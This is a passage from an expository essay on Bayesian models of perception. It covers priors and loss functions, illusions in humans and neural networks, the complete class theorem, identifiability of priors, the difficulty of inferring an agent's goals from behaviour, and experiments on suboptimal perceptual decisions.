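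That last comparison is the strongest part of the evidence. The failure to find slowing with jitter proves little by itself, because the estimated effect was about half a standard deviation, and an experiment with eight people would usually miss an effect that size. Defenders of the slow-speed prior could also argue that jitter made the comparison harder without making the measurement of speed at any moment less precise, so the prior's influence should not have increased.

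Freeman and Powell (2022), in *Perceived speed at low luminance*, got a different result with a different kind of noise, changing the average brightness of the stripes at random eight times a second. Their five observers found the speed harder to judge, and the stripes looked slower, as the slow-speed prior predicts. But the changes in brightness also altered the contrast, so the experiment separates contrast from unreliability less cleanly than jitter does. Freeman and Powell note that Rideaux and Welchman, unlike several earlier groups, had not found that low contrast made speeds harder to tell apart, but they leave open why some kinds of noise slow perceived motion and others do not.

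Freeman and Powell's other experiments went against the simple slow-speed account. Hammett, Champion and Thompson (2006), in *Perceptual distortions of speed at low luminance*, had argued against it on the grounds that moving patterns can look faster in dim light. Freeman and Powell confirmed the effect. In their first experiment, dim stripes had to move 15–20% more slowly than bright ones to look equally fast. The slow-speed account could explain this if people measured speed more precisely in dim light, because more precise measurements should reduce the bias towards slow speeds. People did tell speeds apart better in dim light, but this improvement came from changes in apparent contrast that revealed the speed. Once Freeman and Powell removed this cue, precision was about the same in dim and bright light, and the dim stripes still looked faster. They concluded that the brain combines a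 slow-speed prior with measurements that are already biased.

This combination is untidy, but it covers more of the evidence than either explanation alone. Researchers have used a slow-speed prior to explain errors in touch, which a link between contrast and speed in photographs cannot explain. They have also used it to explain errors in hearing, and *A Bayesian Model of Perceived Head-Centered Velocity during Smooth Pursuit Eye Movement* (2010) applies it to illusions that arise when the eyes follow a moving object.

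Rideaux and Welchman accept that their account could take a Bayesian form, and they do not claim that the visual system is irrational. They argue that earlier models had the wrong source of prior knowledge. If they are right, checking whether the illusion is a good guess requires measuring how contrast varies with speed, rather than counting slow and fast motions. They made that measurement on their clips but did not calculate the best possible estimate from them, so it remains unknown whether MotionNet's bias was the right size even for its own training.

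### When a network shares a human illusion

Rideaux and Welchman argue that MotionNet and the brain make similar errors because both adapted to the same kind of images. But such a resemblance can easily mislead. In *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* (2021), they trained a second network, which, like people, underestimated the speed of a field of dots when some of the dots moved at random. A slow-speed prior would predict this error, but the network made it because it averaged the random dots, whose overall motion is zero, with the others.

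A better-known case involves Rotating Snakes, a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. In 2018, Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported that PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, predicted rotation in the same direction people see. PredNet is based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. The researchers suggested that this theory might explain the illusion.

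Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the result with the original network. They then trained ten more copies that differed only in their random starting values, using the same video. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. No copy predicted rotation in a grey version of the picture, although it appears to move when people look at it. Ten more networks trained on grey video also failed to predict rotation in the grey picture.

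People also differ in how they see such pictures. In an early study of a related illusion, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it in the unusual direction, or saw it alternate. Variation among the ten copies is therefore not enough to rule PredNet out as a model of human vision, though it does mean that predictive coding does not reliably produce the illusion. The failure on the grey picture is stronger evidence against the model.

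In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that estimate motion on the Rotating Snakes illusion. Nine detected real rotation correctly, but only the Dual model produced anything like the illusory rotation, mainly when the researchers shifted the picture slightly to imitate small eye movements. Even then the motion was patchy, and in a red and green version it often went the wrong way.

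Dual has one pathway for moving patterns of brightness and another for more complex features. When Rosario and colleagues retrained it without one of these pathways, or without certain kinds of training video, the illusion weakened greatly but performance on real rotation remained good. Two other models retrained on Dual's data showed the illusion much less than Dual did. So a network can be accurate without showing a strong illusion, and the illusion's strength depends on the network's design as well as its training data.

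A shared illusion is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. The case for MotionNet is stronger than the case for PredNet because Rideaux and Welchman changed the supposed cause and the bias reversed in ten networks trained from different starting points. The equivalent test on people would be to expose them at length to scenes where faint things move fast and see whether faint stripes begin to look faster.

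### An illusion in the wrong direction

In the size-weight illusion, a person lifts two objects of equal weight but different size, and the smaller one feels heavier. Larger objects usually weigh more, so a prior based on size should make the larger one feel heavier. Brayanov and Smith (2010) called this perception "anti-Bayesian". They also measured how well people kept one hand steady while the other hand lifted an object off it, which depends on the motor system's estimate of the object's weight. Unlike people's reports, these implicit estimates shifted towards the weight expected from the object's size.

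Peters, Ma and Shams argued in 2016 that earlier Bayesian models of the size-weight illusion had left out density. If two objects weigh the same, the smaller one must be denser. In their model, the observer compares hypotheses about the objects' relative density and uses the result to estimate their weights. The model reproduces the illusion, and an experiment confirmed a new prediction from it.

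The complaint that Bayesian modellers can choose their assumptions to suit the data applies here too, but researchers can also check this account's claim about the world. Peters, Balzer and Shams measured the volume and weight of everyday objects for a study published in 2015. Among manufactured objects that people can lift, the smaller ones did tend to be denser, but this pattern did not hold for natural objects.

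## Recovering a prior from behaviour alone

Researchers can compare an assumed prior with the world only where someone can measure the world. Elsewhere, they often work backwards, looking for a prior and a loss function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. This is a problem because they can nearly always find such a pair.

Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, give an example from football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet nearly all of them jump early. In 2009, Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued that jumping early is optimal because goalkeepers also care how they feel afterwards, and they feel worse about conceding a goal if they stood still. Bowers and Davis find this plausible. But if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, using a loss function that counted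 only goals.

If we can choose any loss function, we can make any behaviour optimal by assigning zero loss to whatever the person did and positive loss to everything else. Fixing the loss function and varying only the prior limits which behaviours can be made optimal.

### What the complete class theorem guarantees

A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. In the wolf and dog example, suppose half of all wolves but a tenth of dogs look wolfish in a photograph, the same 5 to 1 ratio as before. A classifier whose only input is whether the animal looks wolfish can follow one of four simple rules.

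| Rule | Errors on wolves | Errors on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "dog" | 100% | 0% |
| Go by appearance | 50% | 10% |
| Always answer "wolf" | 0% | 100% |
| Go against appearance | 50% | 90% |

Going against appearance is inadmissible, because going by appearance does equally well on wolves and better on dogs. Each of the other rules is best for some prior. If both errors are equally bad, always answering "dog" is best when wolves make up less than 17% of the animals, always answering "wolf" is best when they make up more than 64%, and going by appearance is best in between.

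The *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, generalizes this pattern. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives a geometric argument for it. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its errors on wolves and its errors on dogs. Choosing between two rules at random gives the points on the line between them, so the available rules fill a shape with no dents. A prior sets the tilt of a straight line, and the best rule for that prior is the point where the line first touches the shape as it moves outwards from zero errors. Admissible rules lie on the edge that faces zero errors. Since that edge has no dents, each admissible rule is a point where some line first touches the shape, and the tilt of that line gives the prior.

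The conditions matter when there are infinitely many possible states. The version in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* requires the states to form a compact set, which roughly means that they have bounds and include their own limits. A rule's expected loss must also change continuously from one state to the next, and no sequence of ever better rules may approach a limit that no rule attains. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) credits Wald with the result for compact sets. The result can fail when the states are unbounded. For example, if an object's speed could be any number, taking each measurement at face value is admissible under squared error, but no prior makes it optimal, although wider and wider bell-curve priors come closer to doing so.

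People sometimes cite the theorem for more than it proves. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes it to suggest that "for any behavior" there is a prior that makes it optimal. A classifier that goes against appearance is a counterexample, unless the loss function also changes to favour wrong answers.

The theorem also does not make the prior unique. Even if both kinds of error are weighted equally, a classifier that goes by appearance could have any prior for "wolf" from 17% to 64%. If the weights are unknown, the prior is even less constrained, because behaviour depends only on the prior odds of a wolf multiplied by the relative weight of missing one. A classifier that expects one wolf in a hundred animals and treats a missed wolf as 99 times as bad as a false alarm gives exactly the same answers as one that expects equal numbers and weighs the errors equally. Daunizeau,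 den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, conclude that more than one pair of prior and loss function always fits the behaviour. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* uses this freedom to replace loss functions with priors altogether, describing an animal that wants food as one that expects to be fed and acts to make that happen.

### The charge of telling just-so stories

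The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained in 2011 that most Bayesian models had too few constraints, because modellers rarely measured the environment or the mental processes involved. In 2012, Bowers and Davis called many of these models "just so" stories that could have explained the opposite result equally well.

One of Bowers and Davis's examples is the Bayesian Reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognize words. Its prior was originally the frequency of each word in the language. People also recognize a word faster if they learned it young, and Norris wrote that the prior could include this. The model's original way of coding letters could not explain why a glimpse of "talbe" helps people recognize "table", so Norris and a colleague replaced it. Bowers and Davis object to Norris's statement that the data had not influenced the model, though they do not mind researchers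 improving a model.

Griffiths, Chater, Norris and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that an experiment can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the Bayesian framework, just as it could not directly refute the germ theory of disease. A framework survives if it keeps producing useful models. They add that other approaches are just as flexible. Someone who models the mind with a neural network chooses its architecture, learning algorithm, starting weights and training examples, and these choices can act as an unstated prior.

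Griffiths and colleagues also say that Bayesian modellers mostly want to find out what problem people are solving, and rarely set out to show that people are optimal. But they agree that a claim of optimality needs strong constraints, and they cite a 2006 study that took its priors from measured quantities.

In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) cite titles such as *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* as evidence that modellers do claim optimality. They had objected that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular prior, because a different prior and likelihood might fit just as well. They had never said that Bayesian models have more free parameters than others.

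The psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2014) partly answers this in *The Bayesian boom* by distinguishing flexible models from vague ones. A flexible model still makes definite predictions once its parameters are set, so researchers can test it at every setting. Some Bayesian models have no free parameters. In 1960s experiments, for example, people saw coloured poker chips drawn from bags and judged which bag they came from. The experimenters had filled the bags, so they knew the correct probabilities.

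By the end of this exchange, the two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that a claim of optimality needs a prior obtained independently of the behaviour being explained. Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023), themselves modellers, write in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* that without constraints on the prior's shape, a Bayesian model can explain practically any bias. The debate did not settle how often two different priors predict the same behaviour, which is a mathematical question.

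### When an experiment can identify the prior

Whether behaviour alone reveals the prior depends on what the experimenter records. The observer who halved every measurement of speed did so because the noise and the width of the prior were both 5. If both had been 10, the average estimates would have been the same, but the standard deviation of the individual estimates would have been 5 instead of 2.5. An experimenter who recorded the individual estimates could therefore have told the two cases apart. In practice, some of the scatter comes from people's imprecise responses. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes simulations in which the width of the prior and the noise were hard to separate. Fixing either one at its true value helped considerably, which is a good reason to measure the noise in a separate task.

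Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, give a much more general answer. *Identifiability* is the question of whether observed behaviour can in principle determine a model's prior, likelihood and loss function. They consider tasks in which a person estimates a single quantity, such as the tilt θ of a line. The person's internal measurement is

*m* = *F*(θ) + δ,

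where *F* converts the tilt into a signal in the nervous system and δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Where the slope of *F*, written *F*′(θ), is steep, a small change in tilt changes the signal a lot and is easy to detect. The *Fisher information*

*J*(θ) = (*F*′(θ)/σ)²

measures this precision. If *J* is four times higher at one tilt than at another, people can detect differences half as large there. The person then combines the measurement with a prior and gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, where the loss is the size of the error raised to a power *p*. Setting *p* to 2 gives squared error, and a larger *p* punishes big errors more heavily. As *p* approaches 0, the best answer becomes the most probable tilt.

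If the experimenter knows *p* and the noise is small, one level of noise is enough to recover everything else. The first step is to recover the precision. Suppose people see lines at 30° and 31° many times, and a randomly chosen answer to the 31° line exceeds a randomly chosen answer to the 30° line 53% of the time. The noise is then equivalent to an error of about 9° in the measured tilt. This calculation doesn't require knowing the prior or the loss function, because they shift the answers without changing their order.

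The prior then follows from the average error. For squared error,

bias = (1/*J*) × slope of log prior + slope of (1/*J*).

The first term is the bias toward values that are more probable under the prior, as in Stocker and Simoncelli's formula for speed. The second is the bias that asymmetric likelihoods cause, away from the tilts that people measure most precisely. Once the experimenter knows *J*, only the prior is unknown. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, 1,000 answers were enough to show its basic shape.

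### How the wrong loss function produces the wrong prior

If nobody knows *p*, the method breaks down. The precision is still recoverable, but at a single low level of noise many pairs of prior and loss function predict the same answers. If prior₁ with exponent *p*₁ fits the data, then exponent *p*₂ fits equally well with

prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × *J*(θ)<sup>(*p*₂ − *p*₁)/4</sup>,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When the answer is the most probable tilt, the exponent counts as −1 in this formula.

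Suppose that a person has a flat prior and minimizes squared error, and that *J* is four times higher for vertical lines than for oblique ones. An analyst who wrongly assumes an exponent of 4 instead of 2 will multiply the flat prior by *J* to the power (4 − 2)/4, or one half, and conclude that the person expects vertical lines twice as often as oblique ones. Other assumptions would give different priors from the same answers.

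| Loss function the analyst assumes | Fitted prior at vertical, relative to oblique |
|---|---|
| Most probable tilt | 0.35 |
| *p* = 1 | 0.71 |
| *p* = 2 (correct) | 1 |
| *p* = 4 | 2 |
| *p* = 8 | 8 |

This happens because the strength of the push depends on the loss function. For an exponent *p*, the push is (*p* + 2)/4 times as strong as it is for squared error. The analyst who assumes 4 therefore expects a push away from vertical that is 1.5 times as strong as the real one. The data do not show this excess, so the analyst cancels it by adding a prior that pulls towards vertical. If people measured all tilts equally well, there would be no push, and the fitted prior would be correct whichever loss function the analyst assumed.

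Testing people at several levels of noise usually removes the confusion. When an image is so faint that it carries no information, a person who expects vertical lines still has a reason to favour some answers over others, while a person with a flat prior has no reason to favour any tilt. With less noise, the rival explanations generally differ only in smaller terms that the formula for the bias leaves out, because the pull and the push both grow with the square of the noise and so stay in balance to a first approximation. The smaller terms grow faster, so testing at two noise levels lets the analyst separate them from the main ones.

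Hahn and colleagues prove that two low noise levels are enough for almost all models of this kind, even if the experimenter does not know how large the noise is. Their simulations suggest that more levels help in practice. With one level, even 40,000 answers were not always enough to identify the loss function, and using four levels instead of one could help more than collecting twice as many answers.

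"Almost all" leaves out a case that researchers use often. People's errors in judging durations grow roughly in proportion to the duration (Weber's law). Modellers often combine this pattern with a prior that is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose one person's prior is centred on 1 second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, and they report the median of the posterior. Another person has a prior of the same width centred on 0.88 seconds and reports the mean. The two give identical answers at every level of noise. Hahn and colleagues propose separating such cases by first exposing people to an unusual mix of durations, so that their prior changes shape. This worked in simulation, but they have not tried it on people.

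### What the reanalysed experiments showed

Hahn and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In one, people reproduced the tilt of striped patches shown for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. Shorter displays should make measurements noisier. The researchers estimated precision separately for each of the five durations and got nearly the same pattern every time, with the highest precision at vertical and horizontal. This pattern also agreed with earlier measurements of the smallest tilt people can detect, and with how common each tilt is in photographs. These are independent checks, so this part of the method seems reliable.

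The loss function was harder to find, as the theory predicts. With 2,000 answers from a single duration, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents usually differed by less than 5, which is weak evidence. With 2,000 answers from two very different durations, the difference could exceed 20. Pooled, all 9,936 answers favoured a high exponent, around 8, and a nearly flat prior. The formula above implies that an analyst who had used one duration and assumed squared error, as many do, would have found a prior with dips at vertical and horizontal.

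A flat prior matches the distribution of tilts in the experiment rather than in the world. Hahn and colleagues suggest that people adjust their prior to a new setting quickly and their precision slowly. The earlier experiment with clusters of patches had suggested a prior with peaks at vertical and horizontal, like the distribution of tilts in the photographs. The two experiments used different tasks, and their analyses made different assumptions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical of everyday vision.

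In the other experiment, people reproduced time intervals. Weber's law and a prior with a single peak explained the answers well, but every loss function fitted about equally well. Simulated answers at four noise levels did not help distinguish the loss functions, since this is the exceptional case.

These results only partly answer Bowers and Davis. They show that a well-designed experiment can rule out rival priors, and that much of the older work, which used one noise level and assumed a loss function, could not. But the proofs assume that people apply Bayes' rule and that their loss function belongs to one family, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. That family excludes, for example, a loss function that reflects a goalkeeper's fear of looking idle.

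### The same problem with goals

Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, reports a question from the AI researcher Owain Evans. If someone promises to clean the house but goes to a party after a last-minute invitation, is that a lapse, or does the person value living for the moment? Software that learns what people want by watching them would have to decide which it was.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a *reward function*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even someone who knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation could not work out its reward function, because for any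 reward function there is a planner that yields the same behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and simply produces the behaviour.

The maze program that took a yellow gem when it could have had a red line may value each action it takes and pick the most valuable one. It may instead have no preferences, and its planner may produce these actions regardless. Or it may dislike each action it takes and always pick the one it dislikes most. All three descriptions fit everything the program does or ever would do.

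Preferring the simplest description does not reliably pick out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the description. Any correct description also generates the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The three odd descriptions each add only a few lines to that program, so no correct description can be much simpler than they are. A sensible description of a person would probably be longer, because it must include facts such as how far an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate or for wine. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the sensible description also gives another of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and fails at all of them.

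The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by examples, and measured length depends on the programming language. The argument from reversal is stronger because it requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little length.

Watching an agent in enough different environments can settle most questions about its goals, but only if the agent is known to be rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring goals needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or mistake. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

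This is consistent with the more hopeful result about priors. Hahn and colleagues could recover a prior because they assumed that people apply Bayes' rule and then minimize a particular kind of loss function. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they fixed the planner in advance.

### How much of this applies to a trained network

*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* applies the complete class theorem to a class of neural networks and concludes that each of them implicitly performs Bayesian inference under some prior. This helps very little in judging a trained model, since the implicit prior may be nothing like the training distribution. The theorem is more useful for showing when a network's behaviour can't be justified. If, under a given loss function, a second network does at least as well as the first in every state of the world and better in some, then no prior that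 gives every state some probability can justify the first network under that loss function.

The results about priors carry over better to networks, because developers know things about them that nobody knows about a person. They can count the training examples, as Rideaux and Welchman could when they gave MotionNet equal numbers of slow and fast clips, and they chose the training loss function. If the network's behaviour on new inputs still reflects that loss function, which someone would have to check, a single noise level is enough to recover the prior. Many classifiers also give a probability for each possible answer, which an analyst can examine before any loss function turns these probabilities into a choice. As with Flores and colleagues' correction for a changed prior, this works only if the scores behave like probabilities.

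An ordinary trained network gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so there is no scatter from which to estimate precision. An experimenter can create scatter by adding known amounts of noise to the network's internal signals over millions of trials. Varying the stimulus, for example by showing patches whose tilts differ around an average, also makes most models identifiable if precision is uneven, though Hahn and colleagues found it less effective in simulations. Either kind of noise could take the network far from its training conditions and change how it processes the image. The proof by Hahn and colleagues assumes that the pattern of precision stays the same at every noise level, although the method worked without this assumption in some of their simulations.

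The method also applies only to a network that estimates one continuous quantity, such as the tilt of a line or the speed of a pattern. Hahn and colleagues exclude models whose hidden variables are discrete or have many dimensions, which rules out most of what a language model does. Where the method does apply, a network allows a test that isn't possible with people. A researcher could train the network on lines whose tilts have known frequencies, recover a prior from its answers and compare that prior with the frequencies.

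Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies fully to networks. Controlling the inputs doesn't get around it, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the behaviour. Knowing the training reward isn't enough either, since a network may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

Researchers can look inside a network for evidence that the proof does not consider, but explanations of a network's internal workings have their own identifiability problem. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), an explanation becomes easier to pin down as researchers require it to answer more questions, and harder as they allow more kinds of explanation.

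We can reasonably assume that a network that does well in training is competent at something, which rules out the explanation that the maze program always acts against its own goals. It may still have gone to the yellow gem because it was looking for yellow things, or because it was looking for lines and mistook the gem for one. If tests on other mazes showed that it could tell gems from lines, a mistake would be less likely, but only if we also assume that the program uses this distinction when it chooses where to go.

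## Telling a wrong prior from a wrong objective or a faulty computation

Changing the maze program's circumstances might reveal why it goes to the yellow gem, because different faults respond to different changes. Watching it go there a hundred more times would not. Suppose three observers in the wildlife park, where half of the animals are wolves, all answer "dog" to the blurred photograph that favours "wolf" by 5 to 1. The first has the wrong prior and expects one wolf in every hundred animals. The second has the wrong loss function and treats a false alarm as 99 times as bad as a missed wolf. The third ignores photographs and always answers "dog". An experimenter could show them a clear photograph that favours "wolf" by 200 to 1, or keep the blurred one and correct either their prior or their loss function.

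| Fault | Clear photograph | Blurred photograph, prior corrected | Blurred photograph, loss function corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | "Wolf" | "Wolf" | "Dog" |
| Wrong loss function | "Wolf" | "Dog" | "Wolf" |
| Ignores the photograph | "Dog" | "Dog" | "Dog" |

Each fault now produces a different pattern of answers. The experimenter has to make the changes separately, because correcting the prior and the loss function together would make the answer "wolf" in both of the first two rows, and she couldn't tell which had been wrong.

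### The procedure and its five outcomes

The general procedure has five steps.

1. State the task, the information the model receives and the loss function.
2. Measure how often each state of the world occurs, both where the model learned and where people use it, without relying on the model's answers.
3. Compute the optimal answer, or approximate it.
4. Compare the optimal answer with the model's behaviour in conditions that nobody used for fitting.
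5. Change the prior, the noise or the payoff, one at a time, and see whether behaviour moves as predicted.

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, recommend similar steps to vision scientists, but they would drop the question of whether behaviour is optimal. They argue that the question has no meaning until someone specifies the assumptions. If observers may use any likelihood, for example, a person who shuts her eyes and guesses counts as optimal. The first step of the procedure rules this out by stating what information was available. Developers also have a practical reason to keep asking about optimality, because the answer affects what they should repair.

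The wolf and dog classifier can illustrate all five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the intended use | In the town, it answers "dog" to the blurred photograph | Better photographs |
| Optimal for the training distribution but not for deployment | It moves to the park and still answers "dog" | Correct the prior |
| Optimal for the trained objective, which is not the intended one | Training penalized both mistakes equally, but its owner is a shepherd who minds a missed wolf twenty times as much | Change the loss function |
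| Worse than optimal even on the training distribution | In the town, it answers "dog" to a clear photograph that favours "wolf" by 1,000 to 1 | Longer training or a better design |
| Undetermined, because the training evidence fits several answers | Every wolf in training stood in snow and every dog on grass, and the new photograph shows a wolf on grass | Examples that separate the animal from the background |

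Only the classifier that fails on the clear photograph has clearly misused its evidence. A model can have more than one of these problems at once. For example, it can have the wrong objective and also pursue it badly. "Undetermined" describes what the training evidence supports. Inconclusive test results are a different problem, which a researcher may be able to solve with more tests.

A researcher's measurement errors can also look like errors in the observer. Aston, Negen and colleagues (2021), in *Central tendency biases must be accounted for*, consider people whose estimates of where hidden objects are drift towards the middle of the range. In one of their illustrations, a person's sensory noise has a variance of 4, but she moves every estimate halfway to the centre. Her errors have a variance of more than 150, mostly because of the drift. The scatter around her average answer for each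 location has a variance of only 1, because halving the estimates also halves the noise. Dividing that 1 by the square of one half recovers the true 4. A researcher who used 150 or 1 instead would build the wrong ideal observer and might blame the person for the mismatch.

### How vision scientists divide up the shortfall

A Bayesian account of a decision has four parts that can be at fault: the likelihood, the prior, the loss function and the rule that turns them into an answer. Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight classes of perceptual task and found reports of suboptimal behaviour in all of them. They also reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people each completed four sessions of judging whether stripes tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person was significantly biased towards one answer. Such biases can cancel out across people, so a group can look optimal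 on average even when few of its members are.

These biases could come from the decision rule, the likelihoods or the loss function. A person may always give the same answer when unsure, which is a poor decision rule. Or she may sense one kind of stimulus less precisely than the other, in which case the likelihoods differ and a biased answer may be optimal. When the task is to report whether a faint signal was present, some people may avoid false alarms because wrongly saying "yes" feels like lying, which would mean they have an unusual loss function.

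In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) showed people the prior on a screen to separate a wrong prior from the faulty use of a correct one. Twenty-four people saw a row of 100 dots, which the researchers described as children in a courtyard seen from above. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball straight ahead, and long throws were less accurate than short ones. People saw where the ball landed and had to pick the child who threw it. The spacing of the dots gave the prior, so nobody had to learn or remember it, and it changed from trial to trial. In the test sessions, the priors were bell curves for one group, single humps of various shapes for another, and mostly pairs of clusters for a third.

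People used both the dots and the ball, and relied more on the ball after short throws, as an ideal observer would. But they were less likely than the ideal observer to pick the right child. Relative to the ideal observer, they did about as well with pairs of clusters as with bell curves. In earlier experiments, people who had to learn a prior with two peaks from experience could need thousands of trials, if they learned it at all. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that complicated priors are hard mainly to learn, and not especially hard to use once they are visible. This conclusion compares different experiments, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed to the difference in difficulty.

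To explain the remaining errors, the researchers used a *factorial* set of models, which covered every combination of three decision rules and three optional ingredients: noise in seeing where the ball landed, noise in judging the shape of the prior, and occasional lapses. This gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 models. The design protects against the common mistake of favoring one explanation over another only because its model also allowed for lapses.

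The model that fitted most people best included a noisy estimate of the prior, lapses and some randomness in the final decision, but no noise in seeing the ball. It also assumed that people had mistaken beliefs about how accurate the throws were, and a version with the true figures fitted considerably worse. So the shortfall had several causes, and the largest were noise in judging the prior and randomness in the decision.

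In the best model, the observer chooses a location at random, with a probability proportional to its posterior probability raised to some power. Suppose that one child has a posterior probability of 80% and another has 20%. With a power of 1, which psychologists call probability matching, the observer picks the likelier child 80% of the time. With a power of 3, the figure is over 98%. Matching fitted the data very badly, because people favoured the likelier answer more strongly than that. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, showed people identical trials twice and found that practised observers repeated their answers more often than matching predicts. The cause of the randomness is less clear. It could be noise in the calculation or deliberate exploration, and the model of Acerbi and colleagues treats them alike.

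### A good strategy carried out badly

Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, argue that suboptimal behaviour, which researchers often take as evidence that people use a simple shortcut instead of Bayesian inference, may come from mistakes in carrying out a Bayesian strategy. They asked 30 people to say whether a set of four tilted ellipses contained a target. Targets tended to tilt clockwise and the other ellipses anticlockwise, and in most conditions the two ranges of tilt overlapped. They had already measured, in a separate task, how precisely each person could judge the tilt of a single ellipse.

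On average, people's sensitivity was 18.1% lower than that of an ideal observer with the same sensory noise. This figure depended on limiting the noise and lapse rate in the fitted models. Without those limits, the shortfall shrank to 11.7%, mainly because the estimated lapse rate rose from 3.7% to 13.7% of trials. For some people it rose above half, which is hard to believe. About a third of the shortfall was therefore hidden in the flexible fit because poor decisions were counted as inattention.

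Stengård and van den Berg also compared people with an ideal observer that had no sensory noise, and divided the total loss between poor vision and poor computation. Computation accounted for about 93% of the loss when the ellipses stayed on the screen until people answered, but 27% when they appeared for only 67 milliseconds.

One shortcut was to report a target whenever the most clockwise ellipse tilted far enough. With errors added to its execution, this shortcut fitted people's answers as well as an imperfect Bayesian strategy did when all the ellipses were equally easy to judge. It fitted much worse when some ellipses were rounder, which made their tilt harder to see. Unlike the shortcut, people gave less weight to the unclear ellipses, as Bayes' rule requires.

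The researchers could not identify the imperfection itself. In their simulations, random noise in the calculation produced much the same errors as an exaggerated belief about how much the tilts varied, so they could not tell a faulty computation from a false belief about the world using only the answers on this task. Acerbi and colleagues had an advantage because they displayed the prior and varied its shape.

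Another way to locate a fault is to fit a model in one condition and use it to predict another. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020), 32 people looked for half a second at 49 circles, 16 in one colour and 11 in each of three others. They named the most common colour correctly 69.2% of the time. From these answers, the researchers estimated how strongly each colour registered. They then predicted how well people would do if two colours were named after the circles disappeared and they had to choose between only those two.

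An observer that kept the signals for all four colours would be right 84.2% of the time. One that kept only the strongest signal would have to guess whenever that colour was not one of the two on offer, and would be right 79.7% of the time. People scored 78%. With six symbols instead of four colours, the same two observers would be right 77.5% and 70.1% of the time, and people scored 71.6%. Most of the information about the weaker signals was apparently lost before the decision.

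Whether to call the decision itself suboptimal depends on what counts as its input. People used the four signals badly, but they did about as well as anyone could with only the strongest one. The same question applies to neural networks, because early layers may discard information that later layers need. If we are judging the whole network, everything in its input counts as available information.

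### Transfer tests

An observer can also give optimal answers without knowing why they are optimal. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, describe a process that combines sensory cues almost perfectly but barely resembles Bayesian inference. They conclude that near-optimal performance is necessary but weak evidence that people compute with priors and likelihoods. A *transfer test* gives stronger evidence. The experimenter changes one component of a familiar task and checks whether people adjust without practising again.

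The observer who halves every measurement of speed illustrates this. Halving is optimal when the width of the prior and the noise are both 5, so an observer who knows the prior and one who learned by trial and error to halve everything give the same estimates. If the noise doubles to 10, the optimal estimate is only 25/125, or 20%, of each measurement. The observer who knows the prior and can see that the noise has grown should switch to 20% immediately. The one who learned by trial and error will keep halving until feedback shows that this no longer works.

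In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, people had to locate a hidden octopus from eight dots representing its tentacles. The octopus's location was drawn from one of two prior distributions, which people could learn from feedback. The dots had low or medium scatter in the first three blocks of trials, and the researchers added a high level in the last two. People adjusted to the high scatter less than an ideal observer would.

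That result could mean that people failed to transfer what they knew, or that they transferred a mistaken estimate of the prior. To separate these explanations, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, used each person's answers during training to work out what that person had learned. They then divided the person's actual adjustment by the adjustment that this knowledge implied. A score of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. In the example above, an observer who moved from 50% to 35%, halfway to the correct 20%, would score 0.5.

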